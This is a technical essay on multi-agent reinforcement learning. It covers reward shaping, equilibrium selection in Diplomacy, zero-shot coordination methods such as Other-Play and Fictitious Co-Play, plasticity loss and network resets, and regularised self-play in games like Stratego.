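A longer game has too many possible reward functions to sample at random. Tang and colleagues instead list a few events that earn rewards and vary only the weight of each. After choosing the best pair, they fine-tune it by training it further on the original rewards. They begin by retraining only the value estimate, because it still predicts the altered rewards.

They tested the method in Monster-Hunt, where two agents share a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearer agent. An apple is worth 2 points, catching the monster together earns each agent 5, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. The method consistently scored higher than six alternatives, including a shared reward, a bonus for unfamiliar observations and parallel runs with different seeds. When trained with one set of altered reward weights, the agents sometimes learned to meet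 and chase the monster together, and sometimes only to wait for it in a corner. With the full method, which includes fine-tuning, they always learned to chase it together.

The other main test was a simplified version of Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround fleeing prey together, but the larger agent may eat its partner. In the standard setting an agent is penalised for the mass it loses, and in the aggressive setting it is not. The average rewards were:

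| Training | Standard setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary training with a novelty bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best altered reward, before fine-tuning | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Best altered reward, after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Tang and colleagues call the second row population-based training, but its agents never copied one another, so it tests random restarts. Restarts did as well as altered rewards did before fine-tuning in the standard setting, but in the aggressive setting they added nothing and almost never found cooperation. Ordinary runs also varied much more in the standard setting, with a standard deviation of 0.8 compared with 0.1 in the aggressive one. This fits the idea that restarts help when runs already reach different outcomes.

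These results come from three seeds, and the aggressive setting used only five altered rewards, so the restart baseline was small too. The best agents in that setting also benefited from a quirk of the rules. They took turns letting each other eat part of their mass, which rewarded the eater without penalizing the other.

A larger obstacle is that someone has to know which rewards to vary. For Agar.io, Tang and colleagues chose to vary the bonus for eating the other learner and how much the two learners shared their rewards. Sharing all rewards was not enough, because in the aggressive setting the smaller agent then waited in a corner to be eaten. A game that rewards only the final result has no separate event rewards to vary unless the developer adds some.

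### When separate runs cannot play together

Restarts can also reach equilibria that are equally good but incompatible. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time. An attack often succeeds only with support from another unit, which may belong to another player, and the support order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must guess what others will do.

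In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the agent DORA by self-play without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, so DORA's network proposes a short list of actions and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among them. To explore, DORA changes the orders of neighbouring units in a promising action and adds the result to the list if it does better against that equilibrium. In a two-player variant, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo, while trying random legal actions raised it only to 956.

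DORA was superhuman in the two-player variant. It scored 78% over 26 games against top players, who could practise against it first. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, so it did not matter which one DORA approached in training.

With seven players, the equilibrium that training reached mattered a great deal. A player's score depends on its share of the supply centres, and equally strong players average 14.3%. One DORA agent scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again with a different seed. One agent from the original run scored 7.5% against six from the new run, and one from the new run scored 3.2% against six from the original. Agents from both runs had learned to play well among their own copies, but did poorly when the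 other six players came from the other run.

#### Using human games to choose the equilibrium

More restarts would probably have produced more private conventions. An agent that has to play with people needs the conventions people use, and it can learn those from records of their games.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a successor, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty towards a policy τ that imitates human players. With a penalty of strength λ, the search settles on action probabilities proportional to

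τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated score, between 0 and 1. Suppose people choose one attack 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. If both are worth the same, the agent copies the human proportions. If the alternative is worth 0.05 more, the agent picks it about 15% of the time when λ is 0.1, and 94% of the time when λ is 0.01. The penalty therefore settles arbitrary choices in favour of human habit, but still lets the agent depart from habit when the gain is large enough. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values and mostly plays with a low one itself.

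Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The scores, with an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is much larger than that uncertainty.

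An agent that started from the imitation network but trained without the penalty still drifted away from human play. In games among a mixed group of agents, it scored 15%, close to DORA's 13% and far below the 28% and 29% of the two Diplodocus versions. AlphaStar used the same kind of penalty mainly to preserve strategies worth exploring, but in Diplomacy it is mainly useful for keeping training near the equilibrium that people play.

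### Other-Play: avoiding arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to train agents so that separate runs are less likely to settle on incompatible strategies. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

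Self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, which are indistinguishable from each other. Two separately trained agents therefore choose the same lever only one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. They would do better to choose the 0.9-point lever, since it is the only one they can both identify.

Other-Play finds it by training an agent with a relabelled copy of its own policy. If φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two 1-point levers, the agent maximises

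E[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

averaged over all such relabellings. A policy that always pulls one particular 1-point lever now usually misses its partner. The 0.9 lever keeps its place under every relabelling, so the agent learns to choose it.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about colour and number. The five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them separately for each player in every training game. Each row below covers 12 agents, with four network designs and three seeds for each:

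| Training | Score with itself | Score with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ordinary self-play had produced private codes. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. The prediction task helped as well, probably because it tied play more closely to the actual cards.

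Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on two.

Other-Play removes only conventions that a known relabelling would disrupt. For example, one Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". This convention works however the colours are shuffled, so Other-Play would not remove it. In many games, finding the relabellings is also hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their method avoids the problem by training a series of policies together, each learning to play with the one below it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns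 transformations that preserve the expected score, including some that are not simple relabellings.

Simpler changes to self-play can sometimes help separately trained agents play well together. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) uses a much larger entropy bonus, which discourages arbitrary preferences between equivalent actions, and reports a new best score between separate runs in Hanabi. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between scores within and across runs closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports similar limits in three more games. In one of them, agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with themselves only after their own scores had fallen substantially. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a self-play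 agent whose separate runs play together about as well as each plays with itself, and attributes this to the way the agent represents the game.

### Fictitious Co-Play: restarts as training partners

Separate runs that settle on different conventions can also be useful, because an agent that trains with all of them has to learn to adapt. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call this Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, and saved a copy of each at the start of training, at half its final reward and at the end. They then froze these 96 copies and trained a new agent to play well with a randomly chosen one in each game. The different seeds produce partners with different conventions, and saving copies during training adds partners at different skill levels without extra training.

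The test was Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had shown that agents trained without human data play it very well when paired with copies of themselves, but drastically worse when paired with a model of a human player.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent did much better when its training partners included unfinished copies. Paired with a model of a human player, it delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it had trained with only the 32 finished partners. Paired with an untrained partner, it delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. Also varying the partners' network designs did not improve the results further.

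Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with each kind of agent. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to agents trained through self-play, jointly in a population, or with a model that imitated human players. One likely reason is that the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The comparison with the agent trained with the imitation model is weak evidence about human data in general, because that model learned from only a few games per kitchen.

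A pool of restarts contains only behaviour that the game's reward encourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. All the self-play partners cook onions, so the final agent spoils the soup of a person who would rather cook tomatoes.

#### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Some later methods change how the agent uses its partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains an agent to infer its partner's strategy during play. The agent earned the highest reward in every kitchen except one. In that kitchen, the layout already fixed each cook's duties, and an ordinary best response to the partner pool did better.

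Others vary the kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that one agent trained by self-play across many kitchens could cooperate with new partners, including people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined training across many kitchens with Fictitious Co-Play. They trained six partners in randomly generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late copies of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In two kitchens new to it, it scored higher with 73 people than agents from five earlier methods did, although agents from four of those methods had trained in the same two kitchens. On 100 other new layouts, agents trained in a single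 kitchen, including those from Fictitious Co-Play, failed.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) replaces restarts with a language model that describes different ways to play and then writes each one as a program. An agent trained with these programs outperformed Fictitious Co-Play in four games. With its least compatible test partner in Overcooked, it averaged a reward of 31, compared with 0 for Fictitious Co-Play and 11 for the best alternative. However, the standard deviation across five runs was 45, so some runs must have done very badly. The test partners were hand-written programs, which may resemble PopGen's programs more than they resemble people.

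### More seeds, altered rewards or human data

A handful of ordinary runs is a sensible start because they show whether outcomes vary and provide a baseline for more elaborate methods. If one of five runs reaches a clearly better reward, more seeds are worth trying. If the true success rate is 20%, 14 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success, but one success in five runs is a very rough estimate of that rate.

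If all the runs earn about the same reward, trying altered rewards is a better use of the next few runs, provided the game has separate reward events to vary. The developer should also check cross-play between the runs. If they have learned different conventions, picking the run with the highest score will not make its agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. For that, Other-Play suits games with known symmetries, and Fictitious Co-Play suits games where the developer has enough compute to train a few dozen partners.

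Human data is most useful when the agent must fit in with people whose conventions self-play is unlikely to find, as in seven-player Diplomacy. The developer should penalize departures from human play throughout training, since an agent that only starts from human play may drift away from it.

The equilibrium with the highest reward may be the wrong one to aim for if partners make mistakes. In a stag hunt on a grid, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found that agents that hunted stags earned a team return of about 60, compared with 20 for those that hunted hares. When their partners behaved more erratically, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their reward than the hare hunters did. Before choosing between two equilibria, a developer should test both with partners that make as many mistakes as the real ones will.

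## Resetting networks that have lost the ability to learn

A random restart gives an agent a new network as well as a new starting policy. Sometimes the new network helps because the old one could no longer learn from the games it played. In that case, a developer can often restore the old network's plasticity, or ability to learn, by resetting only some of its layers or units and continuing the run. AlphaStar resets its exploiters for a different reason, which is to get new attacks.

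### How a network stops learning

One reason networks lose the ability to learn is primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early data, which damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They let an agent collect 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot and updated its network 100,000 times on those steps. The agent then trained normally for almost a million steps but never recovered.

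An agent whose network has lost the ability to learn may still collect useful data. In a second test, an agent that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly, but a new agent given the first one's stored experience learned quickly from it. In another task, a stuck agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts without learning anything from them, so better exploration would not have fixed the problem.

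Units can also stop responding. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. A unit that averages 0.04 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.08, so it counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. In agents that played Atari games, the share of dormant units rose throughout training, and dormant units usually stayed dormant. Removing them did not affect performance. A network with many dormant units was worse than a new one at learning to imitate a strong agent.

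A unit can stay active and still hardly learn. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the size of a unit's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, and call the unit stagnant if this ratio is below a quarter of its layer's average. If the weights grow tenfold and the gradient stays the same, each update changes the weights by only a tenth as much relative to their size. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers now favour measurable explanations of this kind over the original idea of early overfitting.

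### Why changing opponents may make it worse

Sokar and colleagues trace dormant units mainly to changing targets, the values the network learns to predict. When they trained a network to classify images, the number of dormant units fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time they shuffled the labels. Agents trained on a fixed set of recorded Atari games still developed dormant units, but the number fell when the targets were also fixed, so new data alone seems to matter less than changing targets.

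Self-play changes the targets as well as the data. A position may be worth 0.8 to a learner until its opponents learn to counter it, and 0.3 afterwards. The network must then learn a new value for the same input, much as it must after someone shuffles the labels. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) lists two further risks for multi-agent training: agents may overfit to early conventions, and sharing one network among several agents may reduce plasticity.

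The loss of the ability to learn is not always severe. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which teams learn a series of cooperative tasks, trained PPO agents for more than 10 billion steps. Performance fell and more units became inactive, but the loss was notably smaller than in earlier single-agent studies. *MEAL* conjectures that separate output layers for each task protected the network. A self-play agent that uses the same outputs against every opponent would lack this protection.

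### Resets for single agents

The remedy that Nikishin and colleagues proposed is to reinitialise the last layers of the network at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent trains on repeatedly. They tested it with three algorithms:

| Algorithm and tasks | What they reset | Interval in steps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
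| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains ranged from 26% to 34%. They were larger at higher replay ratios (the number of network updates per step of experience). At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues) used full and partial resets to increase the number of updates about tenfold.

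Resetting a whole layer also discards units that still work. ReDo, Sokar and colleagues' method, resets only dormant units. It gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, ReDo did better than periodic layer resets and better than weight decay, which keeps all weights small.

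Both methods were first tested on agents with replay buffers. PPO, which many self-play projects use, instead learns from recent games and then discards them. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The agent did worse and worse after the first change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The ant also had no opponents, so an agent can suffer a severe loss of the ability to learn even when its environment doesn't change.

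Continual backpropagation counters the loss of learning ability by replacing the least-used units a few at a time. It measures a unit's use as a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of updates because their outgoing weights start at zero. In one image-classification test, the method replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates. When the method was combined with a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone also prevented the collapse, but it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

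### Resets for cooperative teams

Much of the multi-agent evidence comes from QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent has its own value estimate and a "mixing network" combines these into one estimate for the team. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reset Replay*, added resets to QMIX and four other algorithms that use replay buffers. Their method, MARR, moves every weight θ part of the way back to its initial value θ₀ every 2,000 time steps:

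θ ← 0.8θ + 0.2θ₀

A weight that started at 0.1 and has grown to 2.1 moves back to 1.7. MARR also randomly rescales the network's inputs during training, so that repeated updates on the same data differ more.

The main tests were seven small StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in program. MARR updated the networks 50 times after each training episode, while the standard versions updated them once. After a million steps on five of the maps, MARR had clearly improved all three algorithms tested. On the two hardest maps, an algorithm called ATM did well with MARR, while standard ATM still won almost no battles after 5 million steps. In a pursuit game with six or nine agents, MARR did not help MADDPG, one of the two algorithms tested there.

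Some of this gain comes from updating more often. Without resets, QMIX did best with 10 updates per episode, but MARR with 50 updates still learned faster. Removing the resets at 50 updates greatly reduced the win rate. Resets therefore matter most when training reuses data heavily, which is sensible when the simulator is slow and network updates take little compute.

Yang and colleagues also found that MARR outperformed three gentler alternatives on two maps, all at 50 updates per episode. These were weight decay, layer normalisation (which rescales the outputs of each layer) and a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. MARR's input rescaling may explain part of this advantage. Resets that kept much less than 80% of each weight erased useful knowledge, while those that kept 90% restored too little plasticity.

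#### Poor exploration or poor learning?

Lost plasticity can look like a failure to explore. *Loss of Plasticity* (Zang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents earn a reward only after pushing a heavy box to a target together. One exploration method completed the task 233 times during training but won only 3.2% of its tests afterwards. Zang and colleagues then gave recordings of successful attempts to two networks, one new and one that had already trained for a long time. The new network soon solved the task reliably, while the old one's win rate stayed near zero.

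Their method, PAME, freezes the worn network f and adds a new trainable network g, along with a frozen copy g₀ of g's initial weights. The output becomes

f(x) + g(x) − g₀(x)

At first g and g₀ cancel out, so behaviour does not change. PAME intervenes when the stored experience is at least 1.2 times as novel as it was early in training and the share of active units has fallen below 90% of its early level. It treats only the mixing network, which had lost the most plasticity. In PPO agents, the value network had lost more plasticity than the policy network.

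PAME learned faster or won more than five exploration methods on three football tasks and five StarCraft II tasks with sparse rewards, but it was sensitive to its settings. On one map, it won 56% of battles, but only 27% when Zang and colleagues changed the novelty threshold to 1.0 and 30% when they changed it to 1.4. In a test with a fixed intervention time, treating all the networks performed worse than treating none.

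#### Work from 2026

Liu, Gao and colleagues trained teams on several tasks in sequence and then returned them to the first. Despite ample training, QMIX and a related algorithm did not regain their former performance and did worse than new networks. Stagnant units were concentrated in the mixing network. *PRIME* (2026) describes an earlier study that also found dormant units there, with more of them in larger teams.

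Resets designed for dormant units did not repair stagnant ones. Liu, Gao and colleagues instead freeze a copy of each stagnant unit, then add a new trainable unit and a frozen unit that cancels the new unit's initial output. This method outperformed the earlier ones they tested. They also created stagnant units artificially and found that errors grew as they added more, which is stronger evidence that stagnant units cause errors than a correlation would be. A developer who counts only dormant units could therefore miss stagnant units that are causing errors.

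Resets may also be avoidable. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with many of their connections removed kept their plasticity, while fully connected ones relied on resets. Those tests used a single agent, and the cooperative studies had no opponents that learned, so the case for resets in competitive self-play remains indirect.

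### Choosing and scheduling a reset

If a new network learns more than the old one from the same games, these are the main options:

| Method | Effect on behaviour at first | Main requirement or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the last layers or the whole network | Large drop | Needs stored data or a teacher |
| Move weights towards their initial values | Smaller drop | Tested mainly with stored data |
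| Replace unused units | Little or none | May miss stagnant units |
| Add a new network that initially cancels out | None | Adds frozen weights; timing matters |
| Penalise large weights | None | Too strong a penalty weakens the policy |

When resetting a network that takes images as input, it usually helps to keep the early layers, which have learned to extract useful features. In a team of agents, the mixing network or value network is the first candidate for a reset.

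The interval between resets should be many times longer than the agent takes to recover. In Nikishin and colleagues' SAC experiments, resets were 200,000 steps apart and performance returned within a few thousand steps. Sometimes a single reset was enough. But the agent made 32 updates per step, so even 3,000 steps meant 96,000 updates. An agent that updates less often may need far more games to recover.

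Emptying the replay buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. In self-play, however, old games show how old opponents played, so a buffer of recent games is probably safer than a complete one. Clearing the optimiser's stored state made almost no difference in these experiments, although it generally helped in the Simulation-Free PSRO study. It takes so little compute that it is a reasonable default.

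Performance drops temporarily after a reset. To reduce the drop, Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the reset network on stored data before it acts again, or mixing its actions with the old network's for a while. In self-play, a copy saved before the reset can also serve as the opponent, so that both sides don't play badly at once.

When the data cannot be replayed, replacing unused units is the option with the most direct evidence. Another option is to train a new network to imitate the old one and then resume reinforcement learning, as Nikishin and colleagues report that Igl and colleagues did. In self-play, the old policy can generate as many games as the new network needs to learn to imitate it.

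### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The largest comparison between an old network and a new one comes from Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It beat the world champions in April 2019.

During those months the game's rules, the agent's inputs and the network itself kept changing. Instead of starting again each time, the developers transferred the old weights to the new version, a process they called surgery and performed more than twenty times. To widen a layer, they gave the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as ReDo does, so the agent played exactly as before. They then held the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimiser's record of past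 gradients adjusted. They also had to convert all the saved opponents, and a faulty conversion would have weakened those opponents permanently.

Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining after each major change would have taken 40 months. After the championship match, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final version of everything:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
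| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for network updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Updates made up about 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went into playing the games. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's update computation and won more than 98% of games against its final version. Rerun was still improving when the developers stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill.

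Lost plasticity could explain this result, but so could several other differences between the runs. Rerun trained only on the final rules, had the larger network from the start and used a simpler schedule of settings based on lessons from the first run. OpenAI Five sometimes reused data, training on each piece as many as 2.7 times on average, while Rerun used each piece about once. In small tests, using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Behaviors learned on older versions of the game may also have kept OpenAI Five in a local optimum, even if its network could still learn.

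The order of changes can also matter. Making an item called Divine Rapier available from the start could cause new agents' performance to decline. OpenAI Five did not have this problem when the item was introduced later in training.

A developer could test for lost plasticity by training a new network to imitate the final OpenAI Five, then continuing to train both networks with the same settings and opponents. Both would start with nearly the same policy, so a clear lead for the new network would suggest that the old one had lost plasticity. If both levelled off at the same skill, the policy or the training games would more likely explain the plateau. In either case, a project that has carried its weights through many changes should plan for one final run from scratch.

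## When one regularised learner is enough

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions after training as a single learner, mostly against its current self, without exploiters or a population. Later work suggests that a single learner can also handle games with many rock-paper-scissors cycles, provided that training penalises extreme policies. Where this works, a developer does not need to train a league or maintain a growing pool of policies.

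### How a penalty stops the cycling

A clear example is magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At each update, a player with current policy π_t switches to the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. On its own, this first term would make the player switch to a best response, such as always playing paper.

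The second term is a KL penalty, with strength α, for moving away from a fixed reference policy ρ, which the paper calls the magnet. If ρ gives every action equal probability, this penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

The third term penalises moving away from the current policy, so η acts as a step size. This term slows the learner down but cannot stop a cycle, because the policy it pulls towards keeps changing, unlike the second term's target, which is fixed.

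For a game with a list of actions, the solution is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. The three moves earn −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 on average. With η = 1 and no penalty (α = 0), the update multiplies each move's probability by e raised to its payoff, which gives 0.452, 0.405 and 0.164. Dividing by their sum gives 44%, 40% and 16%. With α = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the update takes the square roots of the three products before dividing by their sum, which gives a more even 39%, 37% and 24%.

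| Updates | No penalty: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | With penalty: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.30 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 44%, 40%, 16% | 0.28 | 39%, 37%, 24% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 14%, 62%, 24% | 0.47 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 13%, 12%, 76% | 0.64 | 33%, 33%, 34% | 0.00 |
| 12 | 79%, 3%, 18% | 0.61 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.00 |

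The players settle within a few updates with the penalty, but without it they cycle from rock to paper to scissors and end up further from the even mixture than they started.

Sokota and colleagues prove that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game of this kind if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the game. An upper bound on the KL divergence from the resting point then shrinks by a factor of 1 + αη with each update.

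#### What the penalty costs

Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case for the method because the uniform reference policy is also the Nash equilibrium. In most games the two differ, and the players settle at a compromise between them. Suppose one of two actions earns 0.5 less than the other at that compromise. A player still chooses the worse action 27% of the time with α = 0.5, but only 0.7% of the time with α = 0.1. Learning is slower with the smaller α because the theorem then requires smaller steps.

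One solution is to begin with a strong penalty and large steps, then reduce both. Another is to move the reference policy. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) trains until the players' policies settle, makes them the new reference, and repeats.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The reference policy starts at 99.9% heads for both players. With a penalty strength of 0.2, they settle at 90% and 26% heads. If those become the new reference policies, the next round ends at about 47% and 39%, much closer to the equilibrium of 50% each. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while MMD with a fixed reference and penalty is only guaranteed to reach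 the compromise. Unless that compromise is itself a Nash equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, some exploitability remains.

These proofs do not cover neural networks. Even for games small enough to store in a table, the theory of ordinary policy gradients is recent. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play reaches a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information. The proof guarantees that at least one policy during training comes close to that equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one.

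### Seven thousand training runs

PPO has a close counterpart to each of the three terms in the MMD update. It increases expected reward, usually has an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each change to the policy. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO's poor reputation in games with hidden information came from bad settings, and tested this on the five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly.

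They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and PPG, a variant of PPO that does part of its value training in a separate phase. The other four were designed for games:

- PSRO, which adds best responses to a pool
- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way of solving games that shifts each decision towards the alternatives that would have done better
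- R-NaD

Rudolph and colleagues ran 50 randomly chosen settings for each of seven algorithms on all five games with three seeds. They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 CPU hours in total.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases, ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO did well only in some runs of Dark Hex. In four of the games, half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, meaning a worst-case opponent wins almost every game. Only a tenth of the settings got below roughly 0.72 to 0.80. In a separate check, MMD reached about 0.14 and 0.20 on two of these games. Those two figures come from trained opponents and may be too low, but they are far below PSRO's.

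Performance depended heavily on the strength of the entropy bonus. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with default settings could easily have concluded that self-play does not work. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* also found that 0.05 worked best in a four-player card game and that a larger bonus hurt performance.

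#### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not proved their hypothesis. They tested five small, two-player, zero-sum games, four of which are variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex. They used the original PSRO and NFSP rather than the many later versions, and exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps, the training limit. This limit disadvantages PSRO, which has to divide its steps among many best responses, but giving each response more steps within the same total did not help.

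The search may also have favoured the policy gradient methods, because it varied their entropy coefficients around 0.05, a value already known to work well, while it varied most other settings around library defaults.

The study did not test AlphaStar's league, so it cannot show whether exploiters are worth adding. It does show that a comparison with PPO means little unless someone has tuned PPO's entropy bonus. Single learners are also still improving. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO and MMD, with about 5% more computation.

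### Stratego with and without millions of dollars

Stratego is a far larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Two projects each trained a single regularised learner to play it without using human games.

DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash. Perolat and colleagues report that it won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs and 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website, where it ranked third.

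*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent trained by reducing the penalty and the step size together. Reducing the penalty too slowly left the agent weak. Reducing it too quickly made the agent improve fast at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

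| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Main test against people | 42 wins in 50 online games | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepNash partly from one of its developers' recollections. They also question its evaluation, because few strong players still used Gravon by 2022 and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

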